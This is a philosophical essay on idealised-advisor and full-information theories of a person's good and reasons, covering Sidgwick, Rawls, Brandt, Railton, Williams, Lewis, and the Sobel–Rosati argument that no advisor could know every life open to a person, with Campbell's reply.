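# Idealised advisors, full information, and whether rational agents would agree about what matters

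## The question and the ideas it rests on

Full-information accounts in moral philosophy hold that what is good for a person, or what a person has reason to do, depends on what that person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Many versions use an idealised advisor, an imagined version of the person who is fully informed, thinks clearly, and has wishes about what the actual person should want or do. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, traces the modern form of the idea to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who worked out a version that he did not accept in the end, and to John Rawls, who took it up in 1971.

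Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981) describes a man who wants a gin and tonic. The bottle in front of him holds petrol, but he believes it holds gin, so he wants to mix it with tonic and drink it. Once he learns that it is petrol, he no longer wants to. Williams thinks it natural to say that the man never had a reason to drink it and only thought he had. What the man would want if he knew the facts seems a better guide to what he should do than what he wants now.

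Two people might look at the same painting by Mark Rothko, both knowing its date, its pigments, what Rothko was trying to do, how critics have interpreted it and how it affects other viewers. One would cross a continent to see it again, and the other is bored. It is hard to name a fact that the bored viewer has missed. If there is none, more information will not make them agree.

The petrol case invites a question about one person: what would someone's informed self want for that someone? The painting raises a question about everybody: would all informed selves want the same things? A full-information account needs an answer to the question about one person. It can do without agreement between people, since its defender can accept that another visit to the Rothko is good for one viewer and worthless to the other. But agreement matters a great deal to anyone who hopes that informed desire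 could reveal what is worth caring about, full stop. Philosophers call it convergence when agents with different starting points come to agree after all have become fully informed and rational. (Even "agree" needs some care: two parents who each want their own child to thrive want the same thing in one sense and different things in another.)

### Desires, reasons and rationality

An instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else, while an intrinsic desire is for something for its own sake. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she has a skiing trip coming up. If she has to cancel the trip and the snow still falls, it does her no good, because she never wanted it for its own sake.

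Each instrumental desire rests on a belief about what leads to what, so it is clear how facts bear on it. How facts bear on intrinsic desires is less clear. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, but he would probably stop wanting it if he knew what it would do to him. Depending on his psychology, he might instead keep the craving and acquire a stronger desire not to be ill. So information can change what people want for its own sake, but nothing so far guarantees that it will, or determines how.

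A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or wanting something, whether or not it moves anyone. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, describes a hotel guest who falsely believes that the hotel is on fire. Given that belief, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to jump. If the canal has frozen over and he has not noticed, he has a reason not to jump, though it cannot influence him. On Parfit's view, reasons depend on the facts, while the rationality of a desire or an act depends on the person's beliefs. When someone knows the relevant facts, what they have reason to want or do coincides with what is rational for them to want or do. This partly explains the appeal of consulting a fully informed person. Parfit admits that his definition does not explain much, because "counts in favour of" means the same as "is a reason for".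 He doubts that anyone can explain the notion in other terms.

The effect of adding "rational" to "informed" depends on the kind of rationality. Procedural rationality means reasoning well from whatever one starts with, and it requires no particular end. On Williams's broad account of good reasoning, people can look for means, fit several aims together by pursuing them one after another, and decide which of two conflicting aims they care about more. They can work out what would make an evening entertaining, given that they want entertainment. They can also imagine an outcome vividly enough to lose their desire for it or to gain a new one.

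Substantive rationality also requires wanting, or not wanting, certain things. In *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, Heathwood discusses Parfit's example of a smoker who does not care what happens to him in the further future, and who would still not care after informed deliberation. The smoker can be procedurally rational, because he need not have made any mistake in reasoning from his aims. But a believer in substantive rationality can reply that his indifference is itself irrational.

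The choice between these conceptions of rationality affects how interesting convergence would be. If being rational includes wanting certain things, rational agents want them by definition, and their agreement is trivial. The more ambitious claim is that information and good procedure would be enough to make everyone agree about what matters.

### What makes a thing matter

Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, uses "idealizing subjectivism" for the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of that person would value. If Ann's fully informed self would care about playing the cello, the idealising subjectivist says that this attitude makes playing the cello valuable for Ann. The value realist holds that some things matter whatever anyone wants or would want. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, describes value on the realist view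 as something that people discover in the world rather than project onto it. A realist can agree that an informed Ann would care about the cello, but will add that she would care because she had come to appreciate how good it is to play. The two views may therefore agree about every case and still disagree about whether a thing is valuable because an informed person would care about it, or the other way round.

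They also differ over mistakes. Stroud (1988), in *The Study of Human Nature and the Subjectivity of Value*, takes the core of every form of subjectivism to be the denial that there are evaluative facts. When two people have a purely evaluative dispute, one may prevail, but there is no fact that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Idealising subjectivism leaves some room for error, because if there is a fact about what Ann's informed self would want, Ann may be wrong about it. But if Ann's informed self loves the cello and Ben's is indifferent to it, neither informed self has made a mistake.

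Kirwin observes that if value is out there to find, as realists think, one would expect the people who find it to agree, barring mistakes. Yet plenty of disagreement looks entirely proper. In an example she takes from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, Ronnie loves dancing and so has a reason to go to the party, while Bradley hates dancing and so has a reason to stay away. In response to such cases, most realists concede that some value comes from people's own preferences, but Kirwin does not. She thinks people differ in their ability to perceive kinds of value, much as a janitor and a botanist might notice different things in the same study. The janitor sees a banana skin in the wastepaper basket and the botanist sees a rare orchid on the windowsill, and both things are really there.

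Kirwin's own example is Rothko, whose paintings once struck her as boring red squares. When she came to like them, it seemed to her that they had always had a strange depth and luminosity which she had not been able to see. If that description is right, the bored viewer has missed something, and the two viewers in front of the painting did not both know everything about it. Kirwin does not offer this as an argument for realism, and it would be a poor one, since a new liking might itself change how a painting looks. But it shows that the painting case can refute realism only if "everything" means every non-evaluative fact. The informed-desire theories that Heathwood describes restrict the facts in this way for good reason. If the informed person's knowledge already included what is worth wanting, the theory would presuppose what it is meant to explain.

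### Hume on reason and ultimate ends

Much of the doubt about convergence goes back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act. Reasoning is either about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or about causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to pay what he owes, and without some such aim the total would not move him to act. Knowledge of causes also fails to move a person who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect. Hume infers that reason alone cannot oppose a desire either, because that would take an opposing impulse, which reason alone cannot produce.

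He supports this by claiming that only ideas that represent things can be true or false, and that passions, which include desires and emotions, represent nothing. Being angry, he says, no more involves reference to an object than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. This is the less convincing part of the case, since anger is normally anger at someone for something, but the claim about motivation does not depend on it.

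Hume allows that people can call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when someone acting on it chooses means that will not achieve their end. Strictly speaking, he thinks, the fault even then lies in the judgment. Someone who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent stops longing for it when he learns he was wrong, much as the man with the petrol does. Hume holds that a preference involving no such mistake is not contrary to reason, even if almost everyone would find it monstrous.

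In the later *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, and that he wants health because sickness is painful, but he cannot say why he hates pain. Hume argues that such reasons cannot go on forever, so people must want something for its own sake, and he attributes these ultimate ends to sentiment. In his view, once a person knows every fact and every relation between the facts, there is nothing left to reason about, and the person then feels approval or blame. He notes that Euclid set out the properties of the circle without mentioning its beauty, and explains that this beauty is an effect the circle has on a mind with a certain structure.

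If this is right, fully informed people could disagree about what to pursue. Information would remove desires that rest on mistakes, but two people could still have different intrinsic desires that rest on no mistake, and the facts would not require either of them to change. Hume still expects a good deal of moral agreement among human beings, because he thinks human nature makes people unavoidably disapprove of barbarity and treachery. But his argument doesn't guarantee that a creature with a different nature would agree. He also thinks reason matters in ethics, and relies on it to work out which practices are useful, a difficult question where justice is concerned. Peter Millican, in *Hume's Ethics* (2023), warns against reading him as an irrationalist.

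Williams defends a descendant of this position, but he finds the slogan that reason cannot give rise to a motive too crude. He thinks deliberation often produces new motives, but that it must start from motives the person already has. In a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams holds that if no sound deliberation could lead Owen from what he cares about to enlisting, he has no reason to enlist, and calling him irrational is "bluff". Williams concedes that there is no sharp boundary between deliberation and conversion, so how much disagreement would survive depends partly on how much imaginative rethinking we count as reasoning.

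Opponents object to where Hume's chain of questions stops. Parfit argues that if all of a person's reasons depend in the end on desires the person has no reason to have, those reasons have no solid basis. Heathwood regards this as perhaps the strongest argument for locating reasons in what is worth wanting. The Humean can answer that realists stop somewhere too. A realist who is asked why anyone should want an ultimate end may say that it is simply the kind of thing there is reason to want, which looks just as abrupt to a Humean. The realist does at least have an answer, whereas Hume's man who hates pain had none, but the two sides still disagree about whether that answer explains anything.

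### A person's good, a person's reasons, and morality

Informed desire might explain what is good for a person, what a person has reason to do, or what is morally valuable. An objection to a theory of one of these may not apply to a theory of another.

Heathwood reports another of Parfit's cases, in which a traveller meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again and the traveller never finds out. It is hard to believe that the recovery made the traveller's own life go better, even if he would have wanted it with full information. This is a problem for the view that fulfilling any informed desire is good for the person who has it. Some defenders of the view accept that the traveller benefited. Others count only desires about oneself, but this seems to exclude too much, since a devoted fan may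 well benefit when her team wins. The case does not cast doubt on the idea that the traveller's desire gave him a reason to help the stranger if he could.

Many people think that a passer-by has a reason to save a child drowning in a shallow pond even if he feels no sympathy and could not be brought to feel any. If they are right, his reasons do not all come from his informed desires, though his own good still might. Heathwood argues that one can consistently combine a desire theory of a person's good with the view that reasons come from value. For example, lung cancer would frustrate strong desires that a smoker will have later, so stopping now would be good for him, and that could give him a reason to stop regardless of what he wants today.

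The Self-Interest Theory, which Adams (1989) discusses in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, would tie a person's reasons to that person's good. It holds that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his own life should go as well as possible for him. If so, a conclusion about someone's good is also a conclusion about what it is rational for them to aim at. But the theory is contentious, and Adams and Parfit both reject it. It also does not follow from a desire-based theory of reasons because, as Chappell points out in *Parfit's Ethics*, people may care about more than their own interests, and may even fail to care about those.

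Morality is a further question. Williams says that the trouble with someone whose motives are purely selfish is "not characteristically irrationality". One can call such a person cruel or inconsiderate without claiming that he has reasoned badly. Philosophers who think that moral requirements give everyone a reason to comply will reject this, but they need an argument for their view, and an account of what is good for the selfish man will not supply one. Some moral theories instead imagine an ideal observer, who is fully informed and impartial and is not an idealised version of any particular person. An idealised advisor need not be impartial, because it begins as a particular person with that person's concerns. If every informed person wanted to avoid agony in their own life, that would be substantial agreement about what is good for each of them, but it would be compatible with none of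 them caring at all about anyone else's agony.

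## How the idealised advisor is defined

Thomas Hobbes held that a man calls good whatever he desires. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick begins with this idea and revises it several times, and later definitions of an idealised advisor developed from his revisions. To keep the question manageable, Sidgwick considers only what a man wants for its own sake and for himself, leaving out what he wants benevolently for others.

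### Sidgwick's perfect forecast

People often want things they know are bad for them on the whole. Sidgwick gives the examples of a man who wants champagne that is sure to disagree with him, and a man who wants revenge when reconciliation would serve him better. The drinker foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so they do little to weaken his desire. The champagne may also be less enjoyable than he expected. Sidgwick concludes that what a person desires is only an apparent good.

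There are also good things that people hardly desire. A prudent man learns not to long for fine weather or great fame, since he cannot bring them about, but he still thinks them just as good. Sidgwick therefore asks what someone would want if he believed he could get it by his own efforts and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what it would be like. The champagne drinker already knows the facts, so he needs the emotional part of the forecast.

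To say what is good for someone on the whole, rather than the good of a thing considered by itself, Sidgwick has to include the consequences. He defines a person's good on the whole as what he would now want and seek if he accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, all the consequences of every course of action open to him. Sidgwick has the person compare these courses from his present standpoint because foreseeing the consequences of a choice and never regretting it isn't enough. Some ways of living change what people want, so a man may live "the life of a contented pig" until he dies and never regret it, when he might have been something better.

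This helps someone who has not yet become a contented pig, but it is less clear that it helps someone who already is one, because he compares the alternatives using his current desires. Whether it helps him depends on whether vividly picturing the alternatives would change those desires.

Sidgwick points out that his definition contains no judgment of value. It refers only to what a person would want under certain conditions, which is a matter of fact even if nobody can check it. He thinks this definition is admissible but prefers another, on which a person's good is what he would want if his desires were in harmony with reason and he had only his own existence to consider. The two definitions may give different answers about the smoker who does not care what happens to him in the further future. On the factual definition, his good depends on whether vivid foresight would make him care. On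 the one Sidgwick prefers, his indifference can be contrary to reason even if no amount of foresight would change it. Brandt and Railton, who want to explain value using only the kinds of facts that the sciences study, developed the factual definition instead.

### Rawls's plans of life

Sidgwick describes the final, informed desire as a "hypothetical composition of impulsive forces", which suggests that it depends on the relative strength of a person's impulses. But people's aims compete for time and energy over a whole life, and knowing how strongly someone would want each thing does not settle how to fit these aims together. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, a revised edition of the 1971 book) therefore defines a person's good by a plan of life.

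On Rawls's definition, a rational plan must be consistent with the principles of rational choice. Among the plans that meet this condition, it must also be the one the person would choose with full awareness of the relevant facts and after carefully considering the consequences. The principles are modest. For example, if someone can do everything in Paris that she wanted to do in Rome, and other things besides, she should go to Paris. These principles rule out some plans but usually leave many, none of them better than the others. The person chooses among these using what Rawls calls deliberative rationality. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Deliberative rationality*, explain it as a capacity for reflective choice among the options that remain after the explicit principles have been applied.

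A plan of this kind is less specific about later years, and one of Rawls's principles is to keep options open when we do not yet know which we will want. He expects rational plans to vary with people's abilities and circumstances, so different people find happiness in different things. His definition is also morally neutral. To call a man a good assassin is to say that he has the qualities that people who hire assassins have reason to want, not to approve of him. Rawls needs separate principles of right to get from what is good for people to what is just, so he does not need informed people to agree on how to live.

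He improves on Sidgwick's account by explaining how aims combine, but he says less about how awareness of the facts would alter an aim a person already has. Someone might deliberate very carefully about how to satisfy an ambition he absorbed from his parents before he was old enough to question it.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tries to explain how facts could change desires of this kind. He proposes what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable times (quoted in Murphy 1999). A desire is rational for someone if this process would produce it or leave it in place, and irrational if the process would extinguish it. The process doesn't require a therapist, and Brandt rules out praise, threats and moral exhortation because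 he wants to isolate the effect of the information.

A man might dislike all dogs because one bit him as a child, even though he knows that most dogs are harmless. Brandt would have him picture that fact vividly and often, including when he is about to meet a dog. Repetition matters because Brandt thinks that people acquire many of their desires and aversions by association, and that experience can undo an association when a single piece of news cannot. The dislike is irrational if it fades and rational if it survives all the exposure that could make any difference, even if other people find it silly.

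This partly explains how information affects intrinsic desires. But Brandt lets the result depend on human psychology, so his definition doesn't ensure that two people who went through the process would want the same things afterwards.

Brandt's ideal person is also far from omniscient and needs only what Brandt calls all available relevant information. Velleman (1988) examines the definition of this phrase, which covers, roughly, the accepted science of the person's day, what publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. Murphy contrasts these established facts with the full information that Sidgwick and Railton require.

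The difference between available and full information matters when a danger is still undiscovered. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes a thirsty person who would stop wanting the liquid in a glass on learning that it was poison. Suppose that no chemist has yet discovered the poison. The desire to drink then survives every available fact, and Brandt has to count it as rational. That seems right as a judgment about the drinker's rationality, since he has made no mistake that anyone could have corrected, but the drink is obviously not good for him. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present Loeb's challenge as a dilemma. Brandt ties a person's good closely to how that very person would respond to more information, but he leaves out relevant facts. Railton includes all the facts, but he then relies on the desires of a "Super Me" rather than mine.

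The economist John Harsanyi dropped Brandt's limit in 1982. On his definition, people's rational wants are what they would prefer if they knew every relevant fact, thought as carefully as anyone could, and had the frame of mind "most conducive to rational choice". In a LessWrong post about idealised advisors, crazy88 and a co-author quote this definition.

Harsanyi's condition about states of mind fills a gap in the earlier definitions. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), a symposium of three papers, Michael Smith quotes the philosopher Michael Stocker on how people in despair or exhaustion may see all the good they could win or save and still lack the will to pursue it. A despairing man who knew everything might want nothing, and it would be perverse to conclude that nothing is good for him. But Harsanyi's phrase is hard to make precise. If the right state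 of mind is just a calm and attentive one, the definition remains procedural, but if it is whatever state leads people to want sensible things, the definition assumes a standard of what is sensible.

### Railton and the dehydrated traveller

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about the laws of nature and about A's own body, mind, circumstances and history. The resulting person, A-plus, also makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. So far, this mostly spells out what Harsanyi had asked for. Railton's important change is to ask what A-plus would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A-plus found himself in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A-plus wants for himself. Whatever satisfies an interest identified in this way is non-morally good for A.

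Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He does not realise he is dehydrated, which people often cannot tell by introspection. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, his idealised self, knows all this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids, how quickly they would help, and that feeling better would ease Lonnie's homesickness too. Lonnie-Plus would want himself, if he were in Lonnie's place, to want clear fluids and not milk. Clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, although he does not want them.

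Lonnie can learn this without meeting Lonnie-Plus. In Railton's story, he drinks the milk and feels worse. He then notices a sign for 7-Up, drinks several bottles over the day, and wakes up the next morning feeling much better. After a few more trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without knowing why they help. A-plus is part of the definition of a person's good, but people can learn what is good for them by trial and error. Railton thinks this process often brings people's wants closer to their interests, though he allows that many people never recognise some of their most basic interests.

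According to Railton, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus would want him to want them. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want this. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to an ideally informed physicist who assigns a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. She does so because the laws of physics, not her judgment, make the probability one fifth. Railton is thus not quite an idealising subjectivist, for whom the idealised attitudes make things valuable. He calls himself a realist about value, but he does not mean that some things matter regardless of what anyone would want. The facts he has in mind include what Lonnie is capable of liking and wanting, and he says that value of this kind exists only because humans do.

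Lonnie is an easy case because he already wants to feel better and is only mistaken about how. Railton's account must also cover intrinsic interests, which he defines as those a person has without reference to any other interest. He does not assume that these are the same for everyone, though he expects people who are alike in relevant ways to have similar ones. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that Railton can explain intrinsic interests. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable abroad and does not know about a music festival near his apartment. Suppose music is good for him in itself. Zhuang argues that if only an idealised David could know this, the account threatens to become circular, because David's good ultimately depends on what David thinks is good for him. If we instead infer that music is good for David from his present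 love of it, his good is not independent of his mind. And if we infer it from a love of music that only his idealised self would have, it is hard to see why the actual David, who may feel nothing for music, should go to the festival.

The charge of circularity is not very convincing, since there can be facts about what David would come to want that nobody else can discover. Railton can also accept that David's good depends on David's psychology, because he claims only that it is independent of anyone's opinion about what is good for David. The worry about a love of music that David lacks is more serious, and it is a worry about why David should defer to someone so unlike him.

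### An advisor and not a model

An example from crazy88's post shows why it matters whom A-plus wants things for. A woman wants to see a film but does not know when it starts, so it would be good for her to look up the times. Her fully informed self already knows the times and has no desire to look them up. If she copied her informed self, she would miss the film. Lonnie's case does not show this, because someone with his body and full information would presumably want clear fluids for himself.

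There are two formulas to compare. The first treats A-plus as a model to copy:

X is good for A if and only if A-plus wants X for A-plus.

The other treats A-plus as an advisor:

X is good for A if and only if A-plus wants A to want X.

Railton does not ask what A-plus, a person's fully informed self, wants for himself, because that standard would imply that no new information is ever good for anyone. A-plus has all the information there is and knows it, so he has no reason to want more for himself. But he may still want himself to want more knowledge if he were in the position of his less informed self. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls theories of this type Ideal Advisor theories.

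Idealisation can change a person's powers of thought as well as their information. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, considers a labourer whose informed self wants to do hard mathematics. An A-plus with unlimited powers of thought might well enjoy it, but the labourer might find it only frustrating. An advisor who takes account of the labourer's actual abilities has no reason to recommend it.

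A defender of the model could try to repair it with conditional desires. The informed woman does not want to look up the film times, but she may want it to be true that she would look them up if she did not know them. This gives the right answer, but it relies on what she wants for someone in the position of her uninformed self, as the advisor formula does.

The advisor formula has a flaw of its own, because A-plus can want A to have something without wanting A to want it. An insomniac lies awake partly because he wants so badly to fall asleep. His informed self would like him to sleep and to stop wanting to, so on a strict reading of the formula, sleep is not good for him. Railton's addition "or, more generally, to seek" does not help, since seeking sleep also keeps him awake. It seems better to say that X is good for A if A-plus wants A to have X, and to treat what A should want as a separate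 question.

Railton also has A-plus imagine being in A's place, and this can go wrong. Suppose that Ann would rather die than suffer a severe mental decline, and that Ann-Plus still has this preference. Compared with Ann-Plus, even a healthy Ann is severely impaired. If Ann-Plus thinks of herself as becoming Ann, she may want to die, but that wish is no evidence of what is good for Ann. Railton admits that A-plus may be psychologically unable to set aside his own situation, and compares this to how measuring something can disturb it. His wording is a little safer in *Facts and Values*, another 1986 paper that Loeb discusses, because the informed person only contemplates his present situation. Even so, Ann-Plus has to judge Ann's life by what is normal for Ann.

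### Williams on reasons and Lewis on values

In his account of reasons, Williams also corrects a person's false beliefs, such as a man's belief that petrol is gin, before asking where the person's motives would lead. People can therefore have reasons they know nothing about. But Williams says the unknown fact must be fairly close and immediate. If it is more remote, he thinks we would say only that the person would have a reason if they knew the fact. His account thus requires much less information than Railton's.

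The contrast between a model and an advisor also applies to reasons. The man with the bottle has a good reason to sniff it before he pours, but he would have no motive to sniff it if he already knew it held petrol. An account of his reasons therefore has to consider what would make sense for him given that he doesn't know, not just what he would do if he knew. Williams can allow for this, since a man who wants a gin and has any doubt about the bottle can work out that he should check it.

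In *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his 1989 symposium paper, Lewis (2009) gives an account of value in general. He proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to mean desiring to desire it. A thoughtful addict may desire his next dose without valuing it, because he wishes he did not want it. The ideal conditions are those of full imaginative acquaintance, in which a person vividly and thoroughly imagines how things would be if the supposed value were realised.

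Lewis's version resembles Railton's in that both concern what someone would want himself to want, but Lewis doesn't need an omniscient second self. His conditions require a difficult exercise of imagination that some people can at least attempt. Of the two viewers of the Rothko, the bored one may know as many facts as the admirer and still be unable to imagine being absorbed in the painting, so he may fall short of Lewis's conditions. If he managed to imagine it, he might or might not wish that he could love the painting. Lewis's definition leaves open who "we" are, so if people would want to want different things even under ideal conditions, what counts as a value depends on whom "we" includes.

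### Wishes for other people

Parfit's traveller, who hopes that a sick stranger will recover, is a problem for the advisor formula too. His hope isn't based on a mistake, and his informed self could easily want him to have it. The formula therefore implies that the stranger's recovery is good for the traveller, even though he never hears of it.

Neither more information nor the change from model to advisor will solve this. Railton does not restrict what A-plus may want for A. He even accepts that things others find repulsive might be good for someone, and would rather call them morally bad than deny this. Sidgwick avoids the problem by considering only what a man wants "for himself", and Rosati also notes that only some of a person's informed wants bear on their own good.

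But "for himself" is ambiguous. If it means "for his own benefit", the definition uses the idea it was supposed to explain. If it means only that the desire is about himself, the definition is too broad. A fully informed penitent may still want to suffer for what he has done, but it does not follow that suffering would benefit him. One could instead ask what A-plus would want for A out of concern for A alone. That gives a better answer about the traveller and perhaps about the penitent. But to avoid circularity, a defender of this version would have to describe this kind of concern, which parents commonly have for their children, without defining it as wanting what is good for someone.

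Williams and Lewis do not face this difficulty, because neither is trying to say what benefits the traveller. Lewis can count the stranger's recovery as a value if we would want to want it under ideal conditions, without having to claim that it makes the traveller's life go better.

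## Whether one mind could know every life open to it

Clara is twenty and is deciding whether to enter a convent. If she does, she will live in settled faith, and by forty she will hardly remember hesitating. If she doesn't, she will go to university, slowly lose her belief, and spend the rest of her life doubting most things. Her informed self, Clara-Plus, has to know what both lives would be like before she can want either for Clara. Sidgwick's perfect forecast sets a high standard for that knowledge.

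Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, a paper of 1994, argues that nobody could have such a forecast of all the lives open to them. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reaches much the same conclusion. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To rank the lives open to a person, an advisor must know what each of them would be like to live.
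2. An advisor can know some lives in this way only by living them, with the outlook and the ignorance that belong to them.
3. No single point of view can contain all these outlooks and all this ignorance at once.
4. So no advisor can know every life well enough to rank them all.

If the argument is sound, Clara-Plus could not exist, so there would be no fact about her wants for the theory to use. This is a worse problem than being unable to find out what she wants.

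*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) explains why the theory itself requires an advisor to know what each life is like. Suppose Clara longs for the convent because she imagines unbroken calm, when in fact the sisters quarrel constantly. In a sense, she wants convent life only as she falsely imagines it. Information corrects mistakes of this kind, which is a good reason to give more weight to informed desires. But it is a reason to consult Clara-Plus only if Clara-Plus has an accurate idea of the lives she is comparing.

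Sobel and Rosati give different reasons why someone might have to live a life in order to know it. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already kissed many people cannot find out what it would be like to have their first kiss with a particular person, because never having kissed anyone is part of the experience. Rosati is more concerned with character. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts choosing a life with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. Eating the licorice doesn't change a person's tastes, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person.

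Clara's choice has both features. The nun's peace depends partly on her never having seriously believed that nobody hears her prayers. The doubter takes a pleasure in open questions that the nun would not feel.

### Three ways to learn about a life

Clara-Plus might try to learn about each life from a report, as long as necessary, that describes every event, mood and brain state. She would learn from it that the nun feels at peace during evening prayer, and perhaps that the feeling resembles one Clara had as a child by the sea. Sobel thinks this is not enough for some lives, which can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them. Sidgwick's champagne drinker, who knew what was coming and wanted the champagne anyway, makes this easier to believe.

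One possible reply is that a good enough report of a life could replace experience of it. People do not have to break a leg to know that they would rather not, and most comparisons people need to make may be like this. Clara's comparison is harder. Clara-Plus can learn from a report that the nun regards certainty as the most precious thing she has, and that the doubter regards it as a failure of nerve. But she still has to form a preference of her own, and closer acquaintance with the two lives was supposed to help her do that. A defender who settles for reports gives up the emotional half of Sidgwick's forecast, and some of the advisor's desires may then be for lives as she wrongly imagines them.

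She could instead live the lives one after another, remembering each of them. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, points out that someone who lived through 1963 many times would be properly shocked by the news of President Kennedy's assassination only once. If Clara-Plus has already spent fifty years as a nun, she will live the doubter's life as someone who remembers being certain. She may miss her certainty or be relieved to have escaped it, but Clara would feel neither, because she would never have been a nun. Putting the doubter's life first creates a similar problem, since Clara-Plus would then pray as someone who remembers losing her faith.

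Loeb raises more practical difficulties. Learning enough would take many lifetimes, and, as Campbell reports, Loeb thinks that repetition could itself change a person's reactions and leave them bored, bitter or indifferent. The time hardly matters, because the theory concerns only what Clara would want if she were informed, not how she could become informed. Boredom is a harder problem. Clara has thousands of possible lives, many of them in the same convent, and by the hundredth Clara-Plus might be tired of convent life. We could stipulate that nothing bores her, but then she might recommend a life that would bore Clara, unless she also kept track of what Clara finds boring without feeling that boredom herself.

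The third method is to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Campbell compares this to having a series of dreams that each seem real at the time, then waking up and recalling them all vividly. This method solves the problems of the first kiss and the assassination, because the advisor lives each life without knowledge from the others.

Sobel's main objection, as crazy88 and a co-author explain it, is that suddenly regaining the memory of a life may be very unlike having lived it, if the person remembering has a very different outlook. Clara-Plus remembers kneeling in the chapel, sure that someone was listening, but she also remembers years of suspecting that no one ever was. She now thinks that praying may have been a mistake, a doubt the nun never had. Clara-Plus may therefore be unable to judge the nun's life fairly, even though she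 lived every minute of it.

Sobel adds that the process might drive Clara-Plus mad. The theory could specify a sane advisor, but perhaps no one enough like Clara to speak for her would stay sane. This objection is less troubling than the one about memory, because it relies on a guess about how a human mind would cope with something no human has been through, and because defenders of the theory have already given Clara-Plus powers far greater than the ability to stay sane.

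### Comparing lives from memory

Shemmer summarises the argument as saying that the advisor would have to occupy all the conflicting points of view simultaneously, which is impossible. Stated that way, the argument asks too much of the advisor. Campbell concedes that nobody could fully appreciate a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it at the same moment. But nobody can fully taste chocolate and strawberry at the same moment either, and people regularly compare them from memory. Clara-Plus could have an excellent memory. On this reply, some outlooks do exclude each other, but an advisor need not hold them all at once to rank the lives they belong to.

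Norlin thinks that Rosati doesn't demonstrate that an ideal advisor is impossible, and that in the end she can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. Still, a good memory does not remove one problem. Someone comparing two flavours of ice cream judges both with the same tastes. But on Norlin's account of Rosati, an advisor who could fully appreciate two very different lives would have to be so much of a chameleon that she had no independent personality left with which to prefer one of them. Clara-Plus may remember the doubter's life as a sad one if she is devout when she wakes from her last life, or pity the nun if she wakes as a sceptic. If she wakes as neither, it is hard to see what would make her prefer anything. Murphy quotes Sobel's more general point that the limitations which the theory idealises away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

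The obvious answer is that Clara-Plus should keep the character Clara has now, because we are asking about Clara's good. This at least gives Clara-Plus a standpoint. But remembering two lifetimes would presumably change a character that took twenty years to form. If it didn't, we might wonder whether she had absorbed them.

Campbell avoids the difficulty by asking the advisor only which life felt more satisfying from the inside, which is easier than saying which one she wants for Clara. She can replay any two lives as often as she likes, with no memory of the others while she is living them, and then compare them. A life scores two points for each comparison it wins, one for each that is too close to call, and none for each it loses. Suppose X feels clearly better than Z, but Y is too close to either to call. X then scores three points, Y two and Z one. The comparisons with Z are thus evidence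 of a difference between X and Y too small for the advisor to notice directly.

Campbell argues that all advisors would arrive at roughly the same ranking, whatever their characters, because the satisfaction is already part of each experience and they only have to report it. He considers an advisor who, between lives, is obtuse and cannot appreciate anyone else's viewpoint. He replies that living so many lives would gradually make her less obtuse, which is optimistic. His better reply is that her obtuseness has no effect while she is living a life, so it can only distort her memory afterwards, and she can always go back and check.

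This ranking, however, covers only how lives feel. Campbell points out that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and that most of us, if idealised, would hopefully not want that life. A woman whose husband is secretly having an affair with her sister may also score very well, provided she never finds out. Campbell says he is describing only one part of well-being, and he allows that the demand for a chooser with a standpoint of her own has more force against a theory such as Railton's, on which the advisor's reaction determines what is good. A defender of the full-information account therefore cannot borrow his solution without accepting that a person's good consists entirely in how her life feels.

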